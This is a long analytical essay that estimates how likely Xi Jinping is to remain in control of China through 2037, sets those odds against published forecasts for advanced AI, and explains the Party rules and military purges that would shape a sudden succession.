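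Xi's 14 years in power without any known attempt to remove him are only weak evidence that his risk of removal is low. If the risk had been 5 percent every year, he would still have had about an even chance of lasting 14 years (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49). The case for a low risk rests on the specialists' judgement that he has no organised opponents. The estimate below uses 1 percent a year, and then 3 percent to see how much difference it makes.

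### What is known about his health

Almost nothing is known about Xi's health because the Chinese government publishes no medical reports on its leaders. In September 2012, a few weeks before he took over, Xi disappeared from public view for about two weeks, and officials never fully explained why. Since then, people have speculated that he was ill when he missed foreign summits, including the G20 in 2023 and the BRICS meeting in July 2025. Czin thinks it more likely that Xi trusts his premier, Li Qiang, to go instead and, like many people in their seventies, has become less keen to travel.

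Rumours about Xi have been unreliable. In late September 2022, social media filled with claims of a coup in Beijing, which Asia Society's *China's 20th Party Congress Leadership Reshuffle* (2022) mocked as "another" Twitter coup. Xi began his third term a month later. At a talk during the October 2026 plenum, the scholar Willy Lam said that Xi's health had attracted attention in recent years and that he expected delegates to consider it in their group discussions, according to UDN's *學者：中共五中全會為21大鋪路* (2026). Xi opened that plenum himself and delivered a work report, which rules out the more dramatic rumours but not an early cancer or a weak heart.

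The best-known evidence of Xi's own thoughts on ageing is a conversation with Vladimir Putin that a live microphone picked up at the September 2025 parade. Xi remarked that people of 70 are still children these days. Putin, through an interpreter, talked about replacing human organs repeatedly as biotechnology improves, so that people might grow younger and even become immortal. Xi answered that some people predict humans could live to 150 this century.

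Johnson calls this "chitchat", and it probably was just two men in their seventies talking cheerfully about age. It suggests that Xi isn't planning around an early death, which was already widely assumed. It isn't evidence that he has access to life-prolonging treatment, so the estimate below doesn't add any years for it.

### A survival estimate

The chance that Xi is alive at a given date is the chance of surviving the first year, multiplied by the chance of surviving the second, and so on. If *q* is the death rate at each age, the chance of being alive at 79 is:

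(1 − *q*₇₃) × (1 − *q*₇₄) × (1 − *q*₇₅) × (1 − *q*₇₆) × (1 − *q*₇₇) × (1 − *q*₇₈)

This calculation assumes that an average man's death rate is 3 percent at 73 and that each year's rate is 10 percent higher than the last, reaching 4.8 percent at 78 and 7.8 percent at 83. These rates roughly match national life tables for men in countries such as China and the United States, though no single table has exactly these values. With these rates, his chance of surviving to 2032 is 0.97 × 0.967 × 0.964 × 0.960 × 0.956 × 0.952, or about 0.79. An error of half a percentage point in the starting rate would change the 2037 result by five or six percentage points.

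Unlike the average man, Xi has the best doctors in China and a father who lived to 88. Six men who held supreme power or led the Party after 1949 have died: Hu Yaobang at 73, Mao at 82, Zhao Ziyang at 85, Hua Guofeng at 87, Deng at 92 and Jiang at 96. All six reached Xi's present age, and four lived past 84. The sample is tiny, and those four had all given up or lost their posts long before they died, so their record may be a poor guide to how long a man who keeps working will live. Still, the evidence justifies a second calculation with death rates half as high. Xi turns 84 in 2037, and the share of the six who lived past that age falls between the two results for that year.

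Being alive is not the same as being in control. The last two columns of the table add three other risks:

- Incapacity, at 1 percent a year until he is 79 and 2 percent a year after that. Dementia and stroke both become much more common at these ages. Medical rates don't translate directly, though, because a ruler with mild dementia could keep control for years while his aides covered for him.
- Removal, at 1 percent a year.
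- Retirement, at 5 percent in 2027 and 20 percent in 2032.

These are all assumptions, and readers can substitute their own. Each row gives the position as the congress opens, before any retirement at that congress.

| Congress | Alive, average death rates | Alive, half those rates | In control, average death rates | In control, half those rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 97% | 99% | 95% | 97% |
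| 2032 | 79% | 89% | 66% | 75% |
| 2037 | 56% | 75% | 33% | 44% |

Xi is very likely to still be in control at the 2027 congress and likely to be at the 2032 one. If he begins a fourth term, he has an 18 to 26 percent chance of losing control before it ends. The probability that he is still in control falls to 50 percent in about 2033 with average death rates, and in about 2035 with lower ones. He therefore has a roughly even chance of being in control in 2035, the Party's target date for modernization.

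Xi's health could end his rule before he intends to leave. Deng Yuwen may be right that Xi plans to stay until about 2037, but even if Xi never retires, the chance that he is still in control then is only 43 to 57 percent.

Raising the risk of removal to 3 percent a year lowers the chance that Xi is still in charge to 59–66 percent in 2032 and 26–35 percent in 2037. Suppose instead that Johnson is right and the chance of a real retirement in 2032 is 50 percent. The 2032 row doesn't change, since Xi would be in charge until that congress, but the chance for 2037 falls to 20–27 percent.

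At average death rates, death accounts for about half of the chance that Xi loses control before the 2037 congress. Retirement accounts for a little over a quarter, and incapacity and removal make up the rest, so nearly three-quarters of the chance comes from unplanned exits. The main weakness of the calculation is that it treats the risks as independent. A sick leader is easier to remove and more likely to retire, and a leader who fears removal may hide an illness for as long as he can.

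### Markets and forecasters

Bettors have thought Xi more likely to lose power than the assumptions above imply, at least over short periods. An unofficial copy of Polymarket's *Xi Jinping out before 2027?*, dated 23 August 2026, shows a 5 percent chance that he would lose the general secretaryship by the end of the year, compared with a little under 2 percent under those assumptions. The Polymarket price is the most recent available and may not be exact.

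Taken literally, the price implies a 5 percent risk of Xi losing power every four months or so, or about 13 percent a year. At that rate, he would have only about a 42 percent chance of still being in charge in the autumn of 2032. Hardly any specialist in Chinese politics seems to think his chances are that low. Cheap bets on dramatic events are often overpriced, because some people enjoy owning them and there is little profit in betting the other way.

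The contract's wording may also raise its price. It pays out if Xi resigns, loses the post or is "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses whether the same clause, in a contract on Iran's supreme leader, would cover a ruler who missed an important meeting because he was stuck in a lift. A month in hospital would raise the same question about Xi, and traders would have to price both his illness and the dispute over whether it counted.

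It is also unclear what bettors could know that others don't, since most presumably read the same news as everyone else. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls guessing the Standing Committee's line-up a favourite "parlor game" of China watchers, because the bargaining is hard to see from outside.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Xi Jinping be General Secretary* (2021) asked whether Xi would still hold that post at the end of 2022, which he did. It drew 1,857 forecasts from 295 people, starting in February 2021. *China Politics 2025*, from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied the Chinese economy, correctly predicted that he would hold all three posts in 2025 and have no clear successor. Xi was likely to stay in power in those years, when he was in his late sixties and early seventies. Predicting that he will still be in power in 2037 means assuming that he lasts eleven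 more years, while his yearly risk of death more than doubles.

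## AI forecasts set against Xi's likely time in office

Under the assumptions above, the chance that Xi still controls China falls to 50% between 2033 and 2035. Some prominent forecasts put advanced AI well before then and others decades later, partly because they use different milestones.

### The main forecasts

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed near-term forecasts and has revised them three times since the spring. One milestone it forecasts is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading developer's programmers. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

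The August edition, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), combines three methods. Their preferred method starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

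Today's uplift is the least certain of the three inputs. A study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff reported about 4 in an April survey. The same calculation gives spring 2029 if it starts from 1.2 and spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04. All these dates fall within Xi's expected fourth term, but they assume that the doubling time stays at five months for years.

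The forecasters then adjusted for everything else they knew. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible.

The group revised its forecasts again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. This is a more advanced milestone than the automated coder, one that is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

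Other forecasts give much later dates. A July 2026 copy of the question list from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, shows a median of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count, a system must pass a long conversational test against expert judges, do well on academic and programming tests, and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. The robot requirement could delay the date by years without much affecting who controls the most capable AI.

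AI Impacts, the group behind the survey of researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, gives a median forecast of 2042, five years earlier than the late-2023 result. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports a median of 2050 from its expert panel. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave an 80 percent chance.

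| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Xi's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 73 or 74 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | 74 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | 75 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 | 75 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | 76 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | 77 |
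| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | 79 |
| AI Impacts | Human-level AI | 2042 | 89 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 97 |

### How much weight the November forecast deserves

The biggest reason given for the November revision is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which describes an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR examined internal performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

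The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI itself.

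Lifland and colleagues estimate from these figures that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate (80 percent of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of reaching 1.7 by November. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extending Anthropic's own chart of how much research work it has automated gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the new figure, gives a median of February 2027. They wrote the post quickly and say it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

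Nearly all of these methods start from the same company's recent data, so an error in that data would bias them in the same direction. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Outsiders can't check which figure is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

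AI could also automate AI research without quickly automating everything else. Tadepalli (2026) raises this objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, after largely endorsing METR's findings. People who expect advanced AI to take decades usually accept that AI may soon become very good at AI research, but they doubt that it will then quickly master fields where data are slow to collect. A report about research at one AI company contains no evidence on that point. The objection seems right, and it matters for China's succession because data are slow to collect and success is hard to score in armies and ministries.

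*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, cites OpenAI's published data on the length of task its systems can finish in real internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, that length grew far more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. METR's estimate for Anthropic also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it and the OpenAI data could both be right.

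The slow forecasts have a poor recent record, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual AI progress over the past 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders promised within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. This is a good reason to doubt a median AGI forecast as late as 2050, but forecasters who underestimated recent progress could still be right that the last few steps will take decades.

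Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. His estimate is a more reasonable reading of the METR report than treating 2027 as the likely year, because the report covers only one company and its central number could plausibly be much lower.

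### Why the median misleads

Comparing Xi's age with a forecast's median date leaves out how widely the forecast spreads around that date. In his August forecast, for example, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by June 2027, 50 percent by January 2030 and 90 percent only by October 2070. Xi would be 76 in January 2030 and, on the average death rates used above, would have about an 80 percent chance of still being in control. But half of the forecast's probability falls after that date, much of it after Xi will almost certainly have died.

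The right calculation adds up the years. For each year, take the chance that the milestone arrives in that year and multiply it by the chance that Xi is still in control then:

P(Xi in control at arrival) = Σ *a*(*t*) × *s*(*t*)

Here *a*(*t*) is the chance of arrival in year *t*, and *s*(*t*) is the chance that Xi is still in control in that year. For Lifland's August forecast, the sum is between 50 and 56 percent, depending on how one spreads the long tail between 2030 and 2070, which is at least 24 percentage points below the figure implied by the median.

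For a forecast with a late median, looking only at the median year understates rather than overstates the chance that Xi is in control when transformative AI arrives. If the median is 2050, when Xi would be 97, this method gives about 2 percent. But such a forecast still leaves some chance that AI arrives in the 2030s, and summing over all the possible arrival years, as worked out below, gives about 11 percent.

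### A fast, a middle and a slow forecast

Kokotajlo's August forecast is the fast case because he published enough of it to reconstruct the probability distribution. He gave a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2027, 50 percent by November 2027 and 90 percent by April 2030. The table below spreads the probability evenly between those dates and distributes the last 9 percent over 2031 to 2036. The figures for Xi use average death rates and give his position each autumn.

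| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival | Chance Xi is in control | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 52% | 95% | 49.4% |
| 2028 | 17% | 86% | 14.6% |
| 2029 | 16% | 81% | 12.9% |
| 2030 | 6% | 76% | 4.6% |
| 2031–2036 | 9% | 51% on average | 4.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 86% |

More than half of the total comes from the next 13 months, when Xi is very unlikely to leave office. The November forecast would raise the total a little further, to around 90 percent.

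For the other two cases only the medians are available, so the spread around them is an assumption. The middle case puts half of the chance before October 2032, as Metaculus does. The slow case uses the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, which put half of an 80 percent chance, or 40 percent, by 2050 and leave the remaining 60 percent for later or never. The panel's unconditional median would therefore be some years after 2050. The last column extends the earlier survival table past 2037 with the same rates and no further planned retirement.

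| Period | Middle forecast | Slow forecast | Chance Xi is in control, average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 8% | 0% | 95% |
| 2028–2032 | 44% | 6% | 76% |
| 2033–2037 | 20% | 8% | 41% |
| 2038–2042 | 10% | 10% | 22% |
| 2043–2050 | 8% | 16% | 7% |
| After 2050 or never | 10% | 60% | Close to 0% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives 52 percent for the middle forecast and 11 percent for the slow one. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

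| Assumption | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 86% | 52% | 11% |
| Death rates half as high | 89% | 59% | 15% |
| Risk of removal 3 percent a year instead of 1 | 83% | 47% | 9% |
| Chance of real retirement in 2032 is 50 percent instead of 20 | 85% | 48% | 9% |
| AI arrives one year later | 79% | 47% | 10% |
| AI arrives three years later | 68% | 37% | 7% |
| AI arrives five years later | 55% | 29% | 5% |

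The probability that Xi will be in charge when the milestone arrives depends much more on the AI forecast than on assumptions about Xi. Changing his assumed death rate, risk of removal or plans for 2032 moves it by at most seven percentage points, while switching from the slow forecast to the fast one moves it by 75. Someone trying to improve the estimate would therefore do best to spend most of their time on AI.

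The delayed rows also account for the gap between the coder and transformative AI. If Kokotajlo's August forecast for the coder is right and transformative AI follows three to five years later, the chance that Xi is in control when it arrives is 55 to 68 percent. If it follows within months, as the AI Futures Project fears, the chance stays in the eighties.

The calculation so far treats the arrival of AI as a single date. The view that a succession struggle decides the matter requires Xi's rule to end during the AI transition. The same survival figures give a 7 to 10 percent chance that Xi would lose control during a two-year transition starting in autumn 2028. If it lasted five years, the chance would be 32 to 37 percent, partly because the transition would include the 2032 congress. If it lasted ten years, the chance would be 48 to 57 percent.

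If transformative AI arrives soon and the transition is short, a succession struggle is very unlikely to decide anything. Lifland said in November that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to 12 months. The chance that Xi would lose power in the same 12 months is only about 5 percent. A struggle during the transition is far more plausible if armies and ministries take a decade to adopt AI.

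### When China would have such systems

Most of the forecasts above are about the leading developers, which are American, and Chinese systems have trailed them. At the start of 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that openly released models were four to eight months behind closed ones. This gap is an indirect but useful measure of China's position because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models.

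Both estimates are about a year old and, more seriously, compare only released models. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and attributed the recent acceleration to models of this kind. A Chinese company that caught up with every released model would still be behind the models Anthropic's own researchers use.

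The lag also changes when one side speeds up. Suppose China is seven months behind today, American progress now runs at twice its old pace, and Chinese progress continues at the old pace. In 12 months, American developers would make 24 months of progress at the old pace. China would need 31 months to reach the same level, so it would arrive 19 months later. If the Americans had a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2027, China would have one in the summer of 2029. If Chinese developers also doubled their pace today, the lag would be three and a half months.

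Chip supply will strongly affect which of these is closer to the truth. Tadepalli argues that computing power for experiments, as opposed to training runs, is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, American export controls restrict what Chinese companies would need to speed up in the same way. The controls have tightened this month. Nvidia, whose chips train most advanced models, had already said that it had stopped selling AI chips to China, and it has now also stopped shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Verge reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The same page includes a report that Nvidia chips not approved for export to China had turned up in at least two Chinese data centres. Some chips get past the controls, but smuggling enough to match an American company's whole research programme would be much harder than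 smuggling enough to supply two data centres.

Theft could shorten the lag. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains a superhuman AI researcher, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the finished model. A stolen recipe would save Chinese developers many experiments, but it would not give them the chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of the model, and a superhuman researcher is much more useful in large numbers.

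A lag of about a year is a reasonable central guess for the date at which China has a given system, and three years is possible if the controls hold and theft fails. The one-year and three-year rows in the table above then apply to China. With death rates half as high, the same rows rise a little:

| Chinese lag | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86–89% | 52–59% | 11–15% |
| One year | 79–83% | 47–54% | 10–14% |
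| Three years | 68–75% | 37–46% | 7–12% |

The row with no lag matters even if China is years behind, because it gives the chance that Xi is in power when an American company builds transformative AI first. He would then have to decide whether to negotiate, race, steal or threaten. That decision could matter more than anything he did later with a Chinese system.

### What could link the two timetables

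The formula assumes that AI progress and Xi's survival in office are independent. If they aren't, *a*(*t*) has to be the chance of arrival in year *t* given that Xi is still in control. The difference is usually small because Xi's health does not affect research in California, but a few things could link the two timetables.

An agreed slowdown is the most important possible cause of delay. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz points out that any such action would push back the forecast dates. In the fast case, a five-year delay would cut the chance that Xi is in control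 when transformative AI arrives from 86 to 55 percent. An agreement signed by Xi would therefore make it considerably more likely that someone else ruled China by the time the most dangerous systems became possible, and that successor would have to keep an agreement Xi had made. American negotiators would need terms that could survive a change of leader, such as inspections that don't depend on Xi's word.

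The slowdown could also depend on who rules China. Leaders fighting over the succession might be unable to agree to one, or might want one badly because they had other things to worry about. If a deal is only possible while Xi is well, his decline would make transformative AI arrive sooner, just as China became less able to respond to it. This is speculative, but it is the case where treating the two timetables as independent would do the most harm.

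A successor could cut or raise AI funding, which would change when China gets advanced systems. Because this would happen only after Xi had left office, it would not affect the chance that he is in control when they arrive, but it would affect whether the second or third leader from now faces the decisive moment. If Xi himself decided that China was too far behind and ordered a crash programme, China's lag would shrink and the decisive moment would be more likely to come under his rule.

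A war over Taiwan would threaten everyone's supply of advanced chips, which would delay transformative AI, and a defeat is one of the few things that specialists think might lead Xi's colleagues to try to remove him. Both effects lower the chance that he is in control when transformative AI arrives, so the figures above are somewhat too high for anyone who thinks such a war is likely.

### Results that should change a reader's mind

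The most useful new evidence would be an assessment like METR's at another company, with less of the evidence hidden. If it showed a similar speedup at OpenAI or Google, the fast forecast would be much more credible, and so would the view that Xi makes the decisions himself. If the true figure were close to 1.4, the estimate when other companies' models are included, the middle forecast would be a better guide.

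OpenAI's data on real tasks should provide another test within about a year. If the length of task its systems can finish starts to grow as fast as the benchmarks imply, Naam's objection fails. If the gap between the two keeps widening through 2027, advanced AI will probably spread slowly, which makes a long transition more likely and the succession struggle more important. Anyone who accepted the November forecast should also change their mind if 2028 ends with no superhuman AI researcher and no deliberate slowdown to explain why.

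In China, the most informative event would be a company matching the models that American companies use internally, rather than the ones they sell. A Chinese company reporting that AI had doubled the pace of its research would be nearly as informative, though hard to verify. Either would suggest that the chip limits were failing and that the no-lag row applied.

News about Xi himself could matter more than the earlier table suggests, because the table changes each risk only moderately. If a credible report of serious illness raised his annual chance of losing control to 20 percent, the fast forecast's 86 percent would fall to 65 and the middle forecast's 52 percent to 29. The appointment of a civilian vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission at the 2027 congress would probably move the middle forecast by only about four points. It would be important news about who inherits Chinese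 AI, but Xi would still be likely to rule until 2032.

None of these results would do much to change the mind of a reader who thinks the Party would handle AI the same way under any leader. That would take a large AI decision by Xi that the rest of the leadership plainly wouldn't have made, such as accepting foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. For a reader who thinks AI could make a leader's rule permanent, the forecasts mostly help in judging whose rule that would be. It would very probably be Xi's in the fast case and almost certainly someone else's in the slow case. That other person may now be in his thirties and running a county.

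## How power would pass if Xi died or became unable to rule

Xi is more likely to lose power through death, illness or removal than through a planned retirement. The Party's written rules for choosing a new general secretary are brief and depend on someone being there to call the meeting. Each of Xi's three posts has its own succession process, so three different people could end up holding them.

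### What the rules provide

Under Article 23 of the Party charter, a plenum must elect the general secretary from the members of the Politburo Standing Committee. If Xi died tomorrow, six men would qualify. But Neil Thomas points out in a 2024 Asia Society essay that a plenum could add someone to the Standing Committee and then make that person general secretary.

Getting the plenum to meet is harder. The Politburo convenes plenums, but the general secretary convenes the Politburo, so without a general secretary nobody has clear written authority to start the process. Thomas suggests that Cai Qi, who runs the Central Secretariat, could argue that the Secretariat is entitled to call a Politburo meeting because Article 23 also makes it the Politburo's working body. The Politburo could then call a plenum.

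If Xi were clearly dead, the gap in the rules for calling a meeting probably wouldn't cause a long delay, because no Politburo member would gain by arguing that the Party could never meet again. The gap would matter if two groups each wanted to call the meeting on their own terms, because each could then argue with some justification that the other's meeting was irregular.

The presidency is simpler, because Article 84 of the state constitution makes the vice-president president if the office falls vacant. The vice-president, Han Zheng, is 72 and left the Politburo Standing Committee in 2022, so China would have a head of state who was not in line to lead the Party. On paper he could declare a state of emergency or war, but only on a decision by the legislature or its standing committee, which Zhao Leji chairs. Thomas thinks an "accidental president" could still try to influence the succession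 by blocking government business, especially if he and Zhao worked together. This seems unlikely to decide the succession by itself, but it would give a losing faction something to bargain with.

No known rule automatically fills the chair of the Central Military Commission, either by making a vice-chairman the acting chair or by giving the post to the new general secretary. McGregor and Blanchette explain that, under the Party charter, the Central Committee decides who sits on the commission. The state constitution adds a parallel state commission, normally with the same members, whose chair the legislature elects. The new Party leader would no doubt expect to receive the military post at the plenum that elected him, but his colleagues could support him only on the condition that he not get it. Until the post was filled, the armed forces would have no commander-in-chief.

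### How few votes it could take

Thomas also worked out the smallest group that could install a leader without breaking the Party's rules. He used the Central Committee's Work Regulations, which the Party's General Office has the authority to interpret. On his reading, a majority of the Politburo, which was 13 of 24 members, could meet and call a plenum. The plenum could go ahead if a majority of the Central Committee's full members attended, which was 103 of 205, and half of those present could pass a decision. So 52 people would be enough, provided that they included the 13 from the Politburo.

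The purges have lowered all of these numbers. The South China Morning Post counted 24 vacancies among the full members before the October 2026 plenum filled ten of them, according to UA.News' *China promotes 10 Central Committee members, bypassing five*. That leaves 191 full members, so a majority is 96, and a majority of those 96 is 49. The Politburo has lost three members to completed purges since 2022 and gained General Zhang Shengmin, so it has 22 members and a majority is 12.

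The numbers could fall further. IANS's *Empty seats at China’s plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite*, which relays an analysis from The Diplomat, reports that nineteen of the remaining full members missed the plenum and that only three of them were formally under investigation. The last row below assumes that the Party expels all nineteen, as well as the Shanghai secretary Chen Jining, and leaves their seats empty.

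| | Full members | Needed for a plenum | Votes to win | Politburo members | Needed for a Politburo meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's figures, 2024 | 205 | 103 | 52 | 24 | 13 |
| After the October 2026 plenum | 191 | 96 | 49 | 22 | 12 |
| If the absentees and Chen go too | 171 or 172 | 86 or 87 | 44 | 21 | 11 |

Thomas offers his figure of 49 as a thought exercise, and it should be read only as that. The 49 plotters would need 47 other members to attend the meeting and be outvoted. If their opponents stayed away, the plotters would need 96 people of their own to make a quorum. They would also need 96 if the regulations require half of all full members rather than half of those present. Thomas adds that the plan would need the support of the propaganda system and the security services, and that any new leader would want the vote to look unanimous.

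The purges have changed who gets a vote more than how many votes are needed. The party charter requires alternates to fill empty seats in order of the votes they won at the congress, according to an older English text, China Daily's *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (2010). In October the leadership passed over five alternates and left 14 seats empty. One of the five was Lieutenant General Fu Wenhua, deputy commander of the People's Armed Police, who commanded the Beijing Garrison until March 2025.

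The Politburo can also expel Central Committee members between plenums and ask the next plenum to confirm the expulsions, as it did with the 33 expelled this autumn. In a close contest, whoever controlled the discipline inspectors could try to remove hostile voters before the vote.

Nobody would know in advance whom the committee favored. Xi reportedly rose partly because he beat Li Keqiang in a 2007 straw poll of senior officials. After 2012 he replaced such polls with private interviews, whose results only the leadership sees. In a sudden vacancy, contenders and their potential backers would have to guess how much support each contender had.

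### Who could act first

Cai Qi has the strongest position in the first hours. He sits on the Standing Committee and runs the General Office, which manages the flow of documents to and from the top leaders. Thomas expects him to be the first senior leader to learn of any change in Xi's health. Cai could then decide which colleagues to tell and in what order. He oversees the Central Guard Bureau, which protects the leaders and so knows where each of them is. He also heads the office that interprets the quorum rules.

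These advantages would last days rather than months. The bureau's soldiers answer to Cai but also belong to the army, and they might hesitate if senior officers told them to. The most important unit outside the leadership compound is the Beijing Garrison. Ajirotutu and colleagues found that by July 2025 it had gone four months without a commander, its longest such gap since the early 1960s. An aide who tried to secure the capital would need to know that the garrison's officers would obey him.

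In 2024 Thomas thought a group with ties to Fujian, where Xi worked from 1985 to 2002, was best placed to use force. It probably included Cai, the security chief Chen Wenqing, the police minister Wang Xiaohong, and two members of the military commission, General He Weidong and Admiral Miao Hua. Xi has since purged both officers, so the group has lost its main links to the military. The premier, Li Qiang, heads a second group, whose members knew Xi in Zhejiang. Thomas saw Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who worked with Xi and Li in Zhejiang, as a possible rival power broker. He also cautioned that outsiders know little about how well these men get on, or whether either group would hold together without Xi.

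Ajirotutu and colleagues explain that the Party requires its leaders to record and report their meetings, and that meeting outside formal settings would look like factionalism. This helps protect Xi while he is alive, but it means his colleagues would have to start bargaining after he died.

They would also have no one to settle disputes between them. Under Deng, retired leaders could intervene through the Central Advisory Commission, but it no longer exists, and the former leaders most often rumoured to be challenging Xi are all over 80.

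### The army after Zhang Youxia

The Central Military Commission shrank from seven members to two in stages. The defence minister, Li Shangfu, was removed in 2023. He Weidong disappeared from public view in March 2025, and Miao Hua, who ran the army's political department, lost his seat that June. That left four members, including Xi.

In January 2026 the authorities announced they were investigating Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman and China's highest-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Hürriyet Daily News' *China adopts measures to tighten discipline in Communist Party* (2026) dates Zhang's formal removal to August. The accusations against him included disloyalty and forming factions, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin*. The October plenum confirmed both men's expulsion from the Party.

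Zhang Shengmin, the one general left on the commission, is 68 and made his career in political work and discipline. The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* describes him as an enforcer rather than an operational commander. The plenum promoted him to the Politburo, which had had no military member since Zhang Youxia's fall. According to Thomas, nobody had joined the Politburo between party congresses since 1994.

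The purge also reached the staff who link Xi to the army. The October list of expulsions included two former directors of the commission's General Office, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *刘建超、钟绍军等33人被开除党籍 李云泽被撤销党内职务*. One of them, Zhong Shaojun, became Xi's secretary in Zhejiang at the end of 2002, then followed him to Shanghai and Beijing.

Specialists have read the purges in opposite ways. In July 2025 Ajirotutu and colleagues called the military and security apparatus that Xi relied on "visibly fractured and contested". They thought he was still in charge but that losing Miao Hua had reduced his ability to direct the army. Nye (2026), in *Why Xi Jinping Is Purging China's Top Leaders*, argues that Xi removes powerful men to show that he can remove anyone, not because he fears opposition. Nye suggests that Xi let He Weidong and Miao attack Zhang Youxia's network, dropped them when Zhang produced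 evidence against them, and then disposed of Zhang. This fits the order of events, but outsiders can't confirm it.

Nye is more convincing on Xi's present strength, since many observers had seen Zhang Youxia as the one man who could resist Xi. But Zhang's fall is weak evidence of what the army would do once Xi was gone. The two readings largely agree about succession. Ajirotutu and colleagues expect the question of succession to sharpen infighting, and Nye expects a power vacuum and a fierce struggle whose winner would turn against Xi's legacy.

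A more hopeful possibility is that the civilians settle the succession among themselves, since an army without a commanding figure can't easily choose the next leader. But the new leader would need obedience within days from recently promoted officers who had watched their predecessors disappear, and many would probably wait to see who was winning. McGregor and Blanchette also warn that without an active chairman the army could take a more independent political role. The purges have most likely made a coup harder while Xi is healthy, but they have also made the first weeks after his death more difficult to predict.

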